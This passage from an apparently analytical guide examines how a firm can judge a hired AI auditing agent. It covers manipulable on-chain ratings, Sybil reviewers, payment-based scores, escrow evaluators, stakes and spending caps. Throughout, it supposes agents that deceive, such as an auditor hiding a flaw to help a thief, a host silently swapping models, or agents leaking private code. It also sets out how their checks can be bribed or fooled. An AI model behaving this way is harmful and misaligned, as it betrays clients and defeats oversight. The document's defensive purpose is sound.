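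The foundation also took on OpenSandbox the same day, which could help with permissions. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists OpenSandbox, which Alibaba contributed, as its project for running agents safely. The people who write the security guidance can also draw on a list of the ten main risks of agent skills from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Ankerholz (2026) covered the list in August in *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP*.

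Guidance for users would probably not have stopped the cloned Paperclip skills, because users who followed it and read the skills in the first six days would have found nothing wrong. A registry could have stopped them by giving every update its own hash and continuing to offer the old version until someone had reviewed the new one.

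## Judge whether an agent's ratings mean anything

The firm picked the auditor partly for its good ratings. Each rating is one client's opinion of one finished job, and the agent may have been updated or changed owners since then.

Ratings reveal tampering only if clients notice its effects. If a host swaps a translation agent's model for a weaker one, scores may fall within days, and a sudden drop is a good reason to compare the old and new manifests. An auditing agent that hides one kind of flaw would probably keep its good ratings, because clients rate the report when it arrives and learn of a missed flaw only when a thief exploits it. Most agents also have too few ratings to show a drop. According to Xiong and colleagues, rated agents on Ethereum average two ratings each.

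A developer on Ethereum's discussion forum also objected that a score is a poor predictor of how an agent will do on its next job, since even an unchanged agent's results vary. An average over many jobs would be more informative, provided the jobs took place and the reviewers were real clients.

### How the ERC-8004 Reputation Registry works

To rate an agent, a client sends a smart contract the agent's number and a value. The value is a whole number with a separate count of decimal places, so 9,975 with two decimal places means 99.75. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* lists the other fields, including the service address, two tags that describe what the value measures, and an optional link to a file with details. The file can contain proof of payment or a task number, but the contract doesn't require or check either.

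A client can revoke a rating later, but the rating stays on the record, marked as revoked. Anyone can attach a response to a rating, for example to show that the agent paid a refund.

Any account can rate an agent except the agent's owner and appointed operators. Ethereum's earlier drafts were stricter. In the first, an agent that accepted a job also authorised the client to give feedback on it. The second required the agent's signed permission for every rating and limited scores to a range of 0 to 100. The deployed contract has none of these rules.

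The designers do not appear to have published their reason for dropping the permission, but discussion in Ethereum's forum suggests they did so because it let agents choose who could rate them. A reply there, apparently from one of the designers, explained that the first draft deliberately made permission irrevocable because agents would otherwise withdraw it after every bad rating. But an agent could still refuse permission to a client who seemed likely to complain, or grant it to a hundred of its owner's wallets. A later participant urged the designers to remove the requirement because it did not stop fake reviewers and "merely inhibits feedback".

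That criticism was right about false praise, but the permission did protect agents from bad ratings by strangers. Without it, a rival that has never hired the auditor can post as many bad ratings as it likes.

The designers never intended clients to rely on the raw average. One wrote in Ethereum's forum that people would always combine ratings and weight them by the reviewer's own reputation, which is hard to do on a blockchain. The contract can calculate an average, but whoever asks for one has to supply a list of the reviewers to include. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* describes the registry as a public source of raw signals, and leaves each marketplace, explorer or insurer to filter and weight them in its own way.

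Separating recording from scoring makes sense, but the outside services have to rely on the ratings people post, and those ratings are poor.

### What the recorded ratings contain

Xiong and colleagues argue that a score is trustworthy only if it meets four conditions:

- The ratings behind it measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile ratings cannot move it far.
- Each rating comes from a real job.
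- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They collected 155,300 ratings from the same three blockchains and period as their counts of registrations and found that the plain average of an agent's ratings met none of the conditions.

The scales differ because the contract accepts almost any number and developers choose their own tags. Some reviewers rate out of 100, some rate out of five, and some record only yes or no as 1 or 0. One group on Base used the field for revenue in dollars, with a typical value of about 1,600. Adding one such entry to ten ratings of 80 raises the agent's average to 218, even though nobody has tried to cheat.

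Filtering by tag helps less than it should. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, so reviewers apparently used two scales for the same tag. Xiong and colleagues recommend a public list that gives each tag a unit and a permitted range, which the contract would enforce.

Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings come with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, so almost none include evidence of a real job. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, to any recipient.

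A rating can be genuine even if the payment is missing, since clients can pay in other ways. A monitoring service can also honestly report, without buying anything, that an agent's web address responds. According to SATI's guide, clients are expected to choose particular services for such reports. But these reports can only show the firm that the auditor's server is running, not whether the auditor finds flaws.

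Few ratings include evidence, and those that do are no more trustworthy. On Base, 770 ratings claimed a proof of payment. The researchers' test for linked reviewers, described below, flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without evidence. On Ethereum, the test flagged all 40 ratings that had any evidence. Reviewers write the payment claims themselves, and the contract does not check them against the payment record.

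Scores for the same agent are also almost uncorrelated across blockchains. Among 159 agents that declared entries on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and had ratings on each, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. If both scores measured the quality of an agent's work, agents with higher scores on one blockchain should tend to have higher scores on the other.

### How many false ratings it takes

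Suppose the auditor has ten honest ratings that average 80, and its owner wants an average of 90. With n ratings averaging m, a single new rating reaches the target t if its value is

(n + 1) × t − n × m.

Raising the average of ten ratings from 80 to 90 takes one rating of 11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190. The contract accepts values up to 10³⁸, so one rating is enough to raise the average, however many honest ones exist. One rating can also lower an average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

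A limit of 100 on each rating removes this shortcut. The owner then needs

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

ratings of 100, which is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10. More honest ratings now make manipulation harder, but most agents have very few. Xiong and colleagues calculated that half of the agents on each blockchain could reach 90 with at most one extra rating of 100, and that 68–88% could do so with five or fewer.

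A median, the middle value when the ratings are sorted, resists extreme values better. This table assumes that all ten honest ratings are exactly 80.

| False ratings added | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One of 190 | 90 | 80 |
| One of 100 | 81.8 | 80 |
| Nine of 100 | 89.5 | 80 |
| Ten of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Eleven of 100 | 90.5 | 100 |

False ratings don't affect the median until they match the honest ones in number, but beyond that point they determine it. With eleven false ratings, the owner gets a perfect score. A median therefore protects an agent with a thousand genuine ratings quite well, but hardly helps one with two.

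A median can also hide the behaviour the firm fears most. Suppose an auditor does nine good jobs and helps a thief in the tenth, receiving nine ratings of 100 and one of 0. Its median rating is 100 and its average is 90, but a client who looked at the lowest rating would see the problem at once. A marketplace that uses medians should therefore also show the worst ratings, even though some of them will be malicious.

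Posting a rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base, so the eleven false ratings in the table would cost about 60 cents on Ethereum and 3 cents on Base. For comparison, Xiong and colleagues estimated that agents on Base with at least one attributable x402 payment had earned a median of $0.70 through x402, or 259 times the cost of a false rating there. The estimate understates some agents' income because it excludes payments to shared wallets and through escrow.

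### Reviewers funded from the same source

Many false ratings are easier to detect if they all come from one wallet. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. A more careful cheat creates a new wallet for each rating. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such groups by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet needs a little cryptocurrency to pay its first fee, and somebody has to send it. They found the account that sent each reviewer's first funds, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, including across blockchains. Then they removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated the scores.

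| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on agents that kept some others | Raised the score by 11.0 | Lowered it by 9.1 | Lowered it by 0.2 |

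On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers supplied more than 28,000 ratings. On Ethereum, most agents still had some ratings without the flagged ones, but manipulation seems to concentrate on the agents a client would consider hiring. Of the rated Ethereum agents with a valid registration file and a declared service, 81% had flagged ratings. Where agents also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones had raised the median agent's score by 15.9 points.

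Shared funding suggests coordination but does not prove it. Thousands of unrelated people withdraw cryptocurrency from the same exchange, so their wallets have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but describe no similar exclusion for exchanges, so they may have flagged some honest reviewers. A company that funds its customers' wallets could look suspicious for the same reason.

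The method also misses some groups. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, which the main test ignores. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 were never active again. The researchers found this group by other means. Cheats could also avoid detection by withdrawing money from several exchanges.

The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence against the ratings than the funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings there, and up to 6,295 in a single day. People who had hired the agents would be very unlikely to post ratings this way. But 73% of those ratings were exactly 70, an odd score for owners to give their own agents, so many of the flagged ratings may instead come from programs that score agents in bulk, for reasons that are unclear. The firm should ignore the ratings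 either way, because such a program probably never commissioned an audit.

A separate measurement, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, also found little sign of a working rating system. Most ratings came from ordinary wallets, and agents rarely rated each other. An agent can use an ordinary wallet, so the true number of ratings between agents may be somewhat higher.

Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the total influence of each funding source and extending the ban on self-rating to every wallet that the owner funded. These rules would have blocked the crudest campaigns in their data. But the limit would also give all the customers of a large exchange the combined influence of one reviewer. A list of exempt exchanges would avoid this, but cheats would soon learn to fund their wallets from the accounts on it.

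### Weight each rating by the payment behind it

False ratings would cost more if each rating counted in proportion to the money the reviewer had spent. SingularityNET, which planned the trust registry with Privado ID, studied this idea years before ERC-8004. In 2019, Anton Kolonin, Ben Goertzel and colleagues described a system that weights each rating by the value of the transaction and the reviewer's own reputation. They simulated a market of honest and dishonest participants and compared how much honest buyers lost to cheats under different versions of the system.

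The weighting stops a thousand one-cent purchases from outweighing one large job. It also requires a real payment, which Xiong and colleagues recommend too. Its main weakness is that reviewers may be paying their own agents. If the marketplace charges 2%, the auditor's owner can buy $10,000 worth of audits from itself and lose only $200. Where the only charge is a blockchain fee, this costs a cent or two, whatever the amount.

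Weighting ratings by the reviewer's reputation makes them harder to manipulate, but a group of linked wallets can build reputation by praising one another before they praise the auditor. Simulations help to compare rules, but they test only the kinds of cheating that researchers have programmed. Real cheats can study the published formula and look for the easiest way around it.

### Anduin's score from settled payments

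*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 paper by researchers at Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, proposes replacing ratings with a score calculated from payments alone. Its data cover 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. That is far more than Shen and colleagues counted in a single settlement contract.

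Anduin gives each buyer a personal ranking:

1. It starts with the providers that the buyer has already paid.
2. It finds other buyers who paid the same providers.
3. It collects the providers that those other buyers also paid. These are the candidates.
4. It treats each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid, and measures how much could flow from the buyer to each candidate.

Suppose the firm once paid $4 to a code-scanning service. One other client paid $8 to the scanner and $8 to the auditor, and another paid $1 to each. In Anduin's strictest version, the auditor scores 4, because the score cannot exceed the $4 the firm paid. The version that ranked providers best multiplies that limit by the number of clients who paid both services, here two, so the auditor scores 8.

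The auditor's owner can create any number of wallets that pay the auditor, losing only the fees. But those wallets count only if they also pay the scanner, and that money goes to someone unrelated to the owner. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars on honest providers cannot get a score above m, however many wallets it creates.

They tested the ranking on 813 buyers who later paid a new provider, and calculated what it would cost to manipulate every buyer's list.

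| Ranking rule | Buyer's next choice ranked first | Cost to top every list | Cost to enter every top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers who paid the provider | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount that connected buyers spent on the provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of connected buyers who paid the provider | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, best-performing version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

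The second row shows how weak payment-weighting is when people can pay themselves. Anduin predicts choices about as well as counting connected buyers does, and it costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The factor falls to 11 in the last column, which matters if clients look through several candidates before they choose.

The $8,259 is about a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent altogether. That is a strong result for a market in penny purchases, but much less reassuring for the firm, since a thief needs to mislead only one client. It cost $291 to reach the top of the largest buyer's list. That buyer had spent $12,612, and $291 is little to someone who hopes to steal millions in deposits.

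Anduin measures where money went, but a purchase is weak evidence of satisfaction. The test measured how well the ranking predicted a buyer's next provider, so a ranking could do well by favouring popular services over good ones. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, and that no honest client has ever paid the attacker's agent. An auditor that worked honestly for a year and then turned to theft would have a high score, legitimately earned from real clients' payments.

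Newcomers get no score. A buyer who has made no payments gives Anduin no starting point, and a provider stays unrated until a connected buyer tries it. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day record, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days. If this audit is the first job the firm has given an agent, Anduin cannot help the firm.

Ramji and colleagues give the scarcity of ratings as one reason for avoiding them, citing Xiong and colleagues for a total below 4,000. That figure is close to the number of reviewers in Xiong and colleagues' study, about 3,800, but the study counted 155,300 ratings. There is still good reason not to rely on the ratings, because so few of them come with any evidence that a job took place.

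### Separate scores, private reviews and lasting penalties

An agent can be excellent at finding arithmetic errors but poor at judging who may withdraw money. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore proposes reputations that depend on the context of the work. The firm would look at the auditor's record with programs that hold deposits and ignore its record with simple tokens. This prevents an agent from using praise for easy jobs to win difficult ones.

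A context-specific score rests on fewer ratings than an overall score. An agent with ten ratings spread evenly over five kinds of work has two for each, and the sums above show how easily one more rating moves such a score. ERC-8004's tags could mark the context, but reviewers would have to use the same tags in the same way, and they currently don't. Context-specific scores seem more useful inside a marketplace that defines the categories and checks which kind of job took place.

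Honest clients may not want to post ratings publicly. A rating from the firm's wallet would reveal that it had hired this auditor, and perhaps that a launch was near. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes credentials that would let a client prove it is entitled to review an agent without revealing its address. A one-time code prevents the client from using the same entitlement twice. This could increase the number of honest reviews, but only if the credentials are issued carefully. If an issuer gives them to anyone who asks, one person can collect a hundred, and researchers would be unable to trace the shared funding because the addresses are hidden.

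*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would combine an agent's records from several blockchains and make its penalties permanent. An agent punished on one blockchain could not clear its record by unlinking that entry. However, the penalties attach to the identity, so an owner can escape them by abandoning it. TAP would also raise an agent's score by 5 percentage points for each blockchain on which it has ratings, up to 20. Posting one false rating each on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base costs about six cents, so the bonus may reward the false ratings it is supposed to discourage.

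### How the firm can use the ratings it finds

The firm can get some value from the registry if it chooses reviewers before it looks at scores. It could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside every rating from before the agent's latest update or transfer.
2. Look for reviewers that it can identify, such as companies that publish their wallet address, and read only their ratings.
3. Check the payment record for a transfer from the reviewer to the agent's wallet before the date of the rating, for an amount that would plausibly buy an audit.
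4. Contact two or three of these reviewers. Ask what the auditor found, which version did the work, and whether anyone later discovered a flaw that it had missed.

Step 3 often fails even when nobody has cheated. Xiong and colleagues examined 669 ratings on Base that named an x402 payment, and 668 of the payments went to the shared escrow account of the Agent Commerce Protocol. In such cases, the client needs the platform's job record to find out who received the money. The reviewers may also be the owner's friends, so it helps to ask them for details that a real client would know.

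For most agents, the firm will be unable to identify any reviewers. The firm should then treat the auditor as unrated, whatever the auditor's score, and rely on its own test with planted flaws.

### When it pays to cheat once and start again

Even a genuine record shows only that an agent has had good reasons to behave well so far. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how long those reasons last. It treats reputation as capital with two parts, the level of the score and the amount of evidence behind it, so a perfect score from three jobs is worth less than the same score from three hundred. As either part grows, the agent gets more work and handles larger sums.

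In each period, the agent's controller can stay honest, which means spending effort on quality and keeping the future income. Or it can take part of the value that clients have entrusted to it, lose the reputation, and start again from a worse position. In simplified form, cheating pays if

G > L + R + S,

where G is the gain from cheating, L is the future profit lost with the old reputation, R is the direct cost of getting back into business, and S is any stake that the controller forfeits.

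Suppose the auditor's owner makes $3,000 a month from its reputation (the figures are invented). A new identity would earn half as much for eight months before catching up, so L is 8 × $1,500 = $12,000. If R is $500 and there is no stake, the owner gains from any theft above $12,500. The threat of losing its reputation is therefore enough to deter theft from a client whose code guards $5,000, but not from the firm, which is about to hold millions.

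In this model, a better reputation increases L, which encourages honesty, but it also attracts bigger jobs, which increases G and encourages cheating. The danger is greatest when one job is far larger than the agent's usual work, so a long record of small, honest audits gives the firm little protection. A patient thief might build such a record on purpose or buy an agent that already has one.

Cheap identities reduce L further. The owner can build up a second auditor before the theft and move the first one's business to it the next day. On Base, a hundred false ratings for the new identity would cost 27 cents. Gatta and colleagues discuss running several identities at once but exclude it from their main model, so their conditions for honest behaviour may be too optimistic for today's registries.

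The owner's expected loss from a betrayal also depends on whether clients detect it. A stolen deposit is obvious, but clients may not be able to tell whether the auditor hid the flaw or missed it. If they recognise the betrayal only one time in four, the owner's expected loss in the example falls from $12,500 to about $3,100.

Anything that makes an identity harder to replace strengthens a good reputation, such as a credential that names the company behind the auditor. A stake adds S to what the auditor would lose by cheating, though Gatta and colleagues warn that it also makes honest work more expensive and may reduce the agent's effort. The firm can also lower G by limiting how much the auditor could gain from a single betrayal.

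## Match the checks and the money at risk to the job

None of the checks described so far is certain to work, so the firm also has to limit what it would lose if one fails. Most ways of doing this require someone to decide that the agent misbehaved.

| Measure | Who decides that something went wrong | If that party is wrong or bribed |
|---|---|---|
| Staged payment | The client, after each stage | One side loses at most one stage's work or money |
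| Escrow | An evaluator | The provider gets money for bad work, or the client gets a refund for good work |
| Stake | A validator, a vote or a program | An honest provider loses its stake, or a cheat keeps it |
| Spending cap | Nobody; the wallet blocks larger payments | There is nobody to bribe, but the owner may set the cap too high |
| Insurance | The insurer | The client bears the loss unless a court overrules the insurer |
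| Legal recourse | A court or arbitrator | The loser may be able to appeal, at further cost |

### Escrow with an evaluator

Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, the escrow system mentioned earlier, divides a job into request, negotiation, transaction and evaluation, according to Tiger Research's *Virtuals Protocol*. A smart contract holds the money until the work is accepted, and Bankless reports that the parties can call in an outside agent to check the work. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for the same arrangement:

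1. The client creates a job and names an evaluator and a deadline.
2. Client and provider agree on a price, and the client pays it into the contract.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as a hash.
4. The evaluator approves the work, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

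The draft provides no way to appeal an evaluator's decision. A bribed evaluator can approve an empty file, and the client cannot get its money back. The client may also act as the evaluator, and can then read the audit, reject it and take a refund. If the evaluator does nothing, the money returns to the client at the deadline and an honest provider goes unpaid. IETF's *VCAP* (2026), another escrow draft, sends such cases to a human reviewer.

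In the draft's sample code, an administrator has power over the money too. The administrator can replace the contract's code, or raise the fees to 100% of the payment after the client has funded the job. The firm should therefore check who administers an escrow contract before paying into it.

An escrow that follows its rules can still pay for bad work. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems and standards for agent commerce in *SoK*. None fully met the paper's requirement for limiting the acceptance of work that breaks the agreed terms, though seven met it partly or under extra conditions. In the *ERC-8183* forum thread, about the standard of the same name, an evaluator's operator describes a job on a test network. The evaluator gave the job a D and marked its confidence as "insufficient" because the provider's wallet had no past transactions. It then approved the job because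 the only alternative was to reject it. If real money had been involved, the client would have paid because of a score based on the wallet's history.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of payment security, lists ways to corrupt the evaluation. A provider can bribe the evaluator, secretly operate the evaluator itself, fill the pool of evaluators with fake identities, or slip its own evaluator into a job at the last moment. Proposed remedies include stakes for evaluators and randomly chosen committees.

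A committee helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three evaluators each err 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three use the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. A company that builds such committees reported a small test in the *ERC-8183* thread. Three models agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases but on only 40 of 50 difficult ones, where a client most needs the evaluator.

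Fees rule out escrow for most small jobs. Under one fee schedule that implementers discussed, the evaluator earns $0.02 on a $5 job, while the blockchain fee for posting the verdict is $0.01 to $0.05. The implementers raised the minimum job to $1, but at the same rate the evaluator would earn less than half a cent on a $1 job. In their much larger dataset, Ramji and colleagues found a median x402 payment of $0.01, a hundredth of that minimum.

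In the sample code, the evaluator earns a fee only by approving, which rewards lenient verdicts. Implementers in the thread favoured charging the fee for rejections as well. Some platforms keep their fee whatever the outcome. AbbaBaba's *Escrow & Settlement* describes a 2% fee that leaves the contract immediately, so a client who wins a refund on a $5,000 job still loses $100.

### How large a stake has to be

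Suppose a host gains g by cheating on a job, and an audit catches it with probability q. If caught, it loses the gain and its stake, S. Otherwise it keeps the gain. Cheating stops paying when qS is greater than (1 − q)g, which means

S > g(1 − q) / q.

If a host saves $0.50 by using a cheaper model and the marketplace audits 1% of jobs, the stake has to exceed 0.50 × 0.99 / 0.01 = $49.50. This assumes that audits are random and never miss, that the host cares only about its average profit, and that the marketplace can take the stake before the host cheats again. The required stake changes considerably when the conditions do:

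| Change to the example | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| None | $49.50 |
| The marketplace audits 10% of jobs | $4.50 |
| Audits recognise only 42% of substitutions, the lowest rate in the IMMACULATE tests | About $119 |
| The host cheats on 1,000 jobs before anyone can take the stake | About $495 |
| The host also copies data worth $10,000 | About $990,000 |

The last row is still too optimistic because it assumes an audit has a 1% chance of catching the copying. Copying the firm's code doesn't change the answer, so the real chance is close to zero and no affordable stake is large enough.

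The calculation also assumes that the judge is honest. A host about to lose $49.50 would pay a bribe of almost that much, so if the judge will accept $5, the stake deters cheating only about as much as a $5 stake would. One implementer in the *ERC-8183* thread therefore wants evaluators to be assigned partly at random and to put up stakes of their own, larger than what they could earn from a corrupt verdict.

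Mistaken verdicts make honest work more expensive. If 1% of audits wrongly condemn an honest host, the host loses an average of about half a cent per job (0.01 × 0.01 × $49.50), which is half of a typical one-cent payment.

### Spending caps, insurance and courts

A spending cap works without any verdict. If the firm gives its purchasing agent a wallet that holds $50, no trick can make the agent lose more than $50 of the firm's money. In the *ERC-8183* thread, the developer of an early escrow deployment similarly advises keeping less than $100 in each wallet until outside experts have audited the contract. Gong argues that such limits make agents more economically useful because owners can safely delegate more actions. But a cap limits only payments, so the firm's code could still leak through a call that costs one cent.

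Insurance can cover larger losses, but at a higher premium. If the firm holds $5 million in deposits and the chance of theft is 1%, the expected loss is $50,000, ten times the price of a $5,000 audit. An insurer would probably want to know who audited the code, and it could dispute whether a missed flaw was covered.

Legal recourse requires a known operator with assets, so the credentials described earlier matter. According to the specification of AP2, a payment protocol for agents, existing payment systems base authorisation and liability on a human using a trusted interface. A written contract between the two companies, naming a court or arbitrator, would avoid much of the uncertainty about authorisation and liability when an agent pays instead, but it would not help against an operator in a country where the firm cannot enforce a judgment.

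### AgentValve

Setting a higher cap for agents with better ratings is risky, because Xiong and colleagues found that a false rating costs less than six cents. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead bases the cap on a network of trust links. Each link has a monetary limit, and a payment can go through only if a chain of links from the client to the provider has enough unused capacity.

Suppose the firm trusts a code-scanning agent with up to $100, and the scanner trusts the auditor with up to $40. The firm can then pay the auditor up to $40:

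1. Software outside the blockchain finds a route, and the smart contract checks it.
2. The contract pays the auditor and reserves $40 of capacity on both links, so no other payment can use it.
3. If the firm reports good work, the contract releases the capacity and adds a direct $40 link from the firm to the auditor.
4. If the firm reports bad work, the $40 of capacity disappears from both links permanently.
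5. If the firm reports nothing before a deadline, the contract releases the capacity without adding a link.

Suppose a thief runs the auditor and 10,000 other agents, and that $40 link is the only link from an honest agent to any of them. Every payment from an honest agent to the thief must cross it, so honest agents together can never have more than $40 at risk at once. This limit holds even if the thief's agents claim to trust one another with millions.

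Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve's limit on a network of 1,055 owners of registered agents and 1,628 links, built from payments on Ethereum between January and August 2026. They added up to 10,000 fake identities in each of five places. Two simpler rules, based on the number or reported value of good reviews, let exposure grow to 10,000 times its original level. AgentValve's limit stayed the same, as the researchers proved it must.

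Dishonest buyers can still do damage by reporting good work as bad. If routes can have up to 16 links, each dollar an attacker pays honest agents can destroy up to $15 of trust between other honest agents.

An honest new provider starts with no incoming links. It can get one from a "TrustRoot", an account that the system's designers assume is honest, by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's limit. If the firm's first payment through AgentValve were $5,000 to a new auditor, the auditor would need a $5,000 link, and the fee would take everything it earned from the job. It could instead start with small jobs and let satisfied clients add links.

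Even established agents would often find the network's links too small for their payments. In the network built from real payments, 44% of test requests could not go through under any settings for this reason. The median link was worth about $12, and 99% of links were worth less than about $4,000. Larger artificial networks, with more links per agent, carried almost every payment when the contract could split it between two routes.

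A payment over a single link costs $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, before any fee for feedback. Using eight separate routes of eight links each would cost roughly $0.70 to $3.40.

The limit applies to the money at risk at any one moment, so a patient cheat can take more over time. The limit also depends on clients noticing bad work before the deadline, so an auditor that hides a flaw would gain trust. And because AgentValve limits only payments, it protects neither the firm's code nor the deposits.

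### What each job justifies

Suppose the firm pays the auditor $0.20 to scan code that is already public, and $5,000 to audit the private program that will hold deposits.

| Check or limit | $0.20 scan | $5,000 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry, domain and signed challenge | Yes, automatically | Yes, with a credential that names the operator |
| Version and skills | Compare the published hash | Freeze both and put their hashes in the signed report |
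| Attestation | Only if the host already provides it | Yes, from a named cloud company's machine |
| Proof of the model's answer | No; about 6 cents per long request with Sable | Yes, if the model is open; about $13 for 200 requests |
| Questions with known answers | About one call in 100 | Planted flaws, before the firm sends its own code |
| Ratings | Ignore them | Only from clients the firm can contact |
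| Escrow with an evaluator | No | For the test with planted flaws |
| AgentValve | No; the fee could exceed the price | Unlikely to have enough capacity |
| Spending cap | A few dollars a day | Staged payment, and a limit on deposits after launch |

If a firm pays $0.20 per scan, one scan in ten is worthless, and the firm loses only the fee, its average loss is two cents per call. A check that costs more than two cents per call isn't worth buying, even if it catches every worthless scan. Making one call in 100 a test with a known answer adds only 0.2 cents per call.

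The firm should stop using the agent if it fails such a test, changes owner without explanation, asks for private data or requests more than the cap. The firm also should not rely on a cheap scan alone for a decision that puts a lot of money at risk. Launching only because of a $0.20 scan, for example, would put its customers' deposits at risk.

**The $5,000 audit.** The firm can lose its fee, the secrecy of its code and the deposits, and each needs a different safeguard. To protect the fee, the firm could put $500 in escrow for an audit of a test program with planted flaws, which an evaluator can judge without seeing the private code. It could pay another $2,500 when it receives the real report and the last $2,000 two months after launch. A named arbitrator would settle disputes.

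The final payment works like a stake. Suppose the auditor could save $2,000 by skipping half of the code, and flaws planted there would expose the skipping 80% of the time. The stake then has to exceed 2,000 × 0.2 / 0.8 = $500, so the $2,000 the firm holds back is more than enough to discourage it.

The auditor's stake is far too small to discourage theft. If a dishonest auditor could steal $5 million and the firm would catch them one time in four, the stake would have to exceed $15 million. Nobody who charges $5,000 for an audit will lock up that much. Limiting deposits to $50,000 at first lowers the required stake to $150,000. That is still more than most auditors would accept, so the firm also needs an operator it can sue and a second audit by an unrelated party.

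The code is hardest to protect, because the firm cannot take it back after a leak. The best protection is probably to run the auditing agent on the firm's own machine with no outside connection, so that the agent cannot tell its owner about a flaw it leaves out of the report. The owner may refuse, since the firm could copy the agent's prompt. In that case, the next best choice is a machine run by a named cloud company, although the firm should assume that its code may still leak.

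The firm should not send its code if:

- the operator will not identify itself or sign a contract;
- the owner refuses to freeze a version, or the registry entry changes hands;
- a signature, hash or measurement does not match;
- the agent misses a serious planted flaw;
- the agent asks for keys that control the deposits.

If a mismatch appears after the firm has sent the code, the firm should withhold the remaining payments, treat the code as public, and postpone the launch until another auditor has examined the program.

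## Compare the published platform designs

The firm could have found its auditor on several platforms, and the choice affects which of the checks above it can carry out. SingularityNET and Olas have detailed designs for registries and payments. Fetch.ai, Virtuals and Masumi offer simpler listings. Phala runs agents inside TEEs.

Five questions apply to every platform: what it records publicly, who can change an agent after listing, what a client can verify about the running agent, how ratings or stakes work, and what happens when somebody finds tampering. In the tables below, "in use" means that the platform offers the feature, "optional" means that an owner or client has to choose it, and "planned" means that the platform has only announced it. "Not described" means that the published descriptions don't cover the protection, though the platform may still have it.

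### SingularityNET

SingularityNET has a registry contract, a payment contract called the Multi-Party Escrow, and a daemon, which is a program that each provider runs beside its AI service.

| Question | SingularityNET | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What is public? | Organisations, their services and a hash of each service's metadata file | In use |
| Who can change a listing? | The organisation that published it | In use |
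| What can a client verify? | That it has the right metadata file and payment contract | In use |
| | Credentials about an agent's models and audits | Planned |
| Are there ratings or stakes? | None in the registry or the metadata | Not described |
| What follows tampering? | The client can stop paying, but there is no procedure for refunds or penalties | Not described |

According to SingularityNET's *Platform How Tos*, a provider lists an auditing agent by creating an organisation in the registry and naming the accounts that belong to it. The provider then stores the service's metadata file on IPFS and puts the file's hash in the registry. A client looks up the hash, downloads the file and checks that they match. SingularityNET tells clients to do this check themselves, because an attacker who has compromised a client's IPFS software could supply a different file. The provider cannot edit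 the file without changing the hash in the registry, so the metadata is better protected than an ERC-8004 registration file on an ordinary web server.

The metadata file gives the service's web addresses, its price and the account that receives payment. It also has a field called "model_ipfs_hash", which holds the hash of an archive describing the format of requests and replies. A client could easily mistake this for a hash of the AI model. Suppose the auditor's format specifies a program as the request and a list of flaws as the reply. A model that finds every flaw and a model that always returns an empty list would both fit this format, so the hash would be the same for both.

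The daemon doesn't fill this gap. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, it handles authorisation and payment and "passes through API calls to the AI application". The provider controls the daemon, the application and the machine, so it can replace the model behind the daemon without changing the web address, request format or registry entry. A client would need attestation, a proof of inference or one of the statistical tests to detect the change, and SingularityNET's metadata format has no field for any of them.

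The payment contract limits how much money a client can lose. It uses payment channels, in which the client locks up money for one provider and signs a new authorisation with each request. Suppose the client locks up $10 for calls that cost 10 cents each. Its first signature lets the provider collect 10 cents in total, its second 20 cents, and so on. If the fourth reply is useless, the client can stop signing. It loses at most 40 cents and gets the rest back when the channel expires. This works well for hundreds of small calls, but it gives little protection when a client buys a $5,000 audit that arrives in a single reply.

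A dishonest provider could also use the metadata to attack the payment. The file gives the address of the payment contract, and a provider could substitute the address of its own contract, so SingularityNET advises clients to check the address against another source. The file also sets how long a payment must remain valid. A client that accepted any value could have its unspent money locked up for years.

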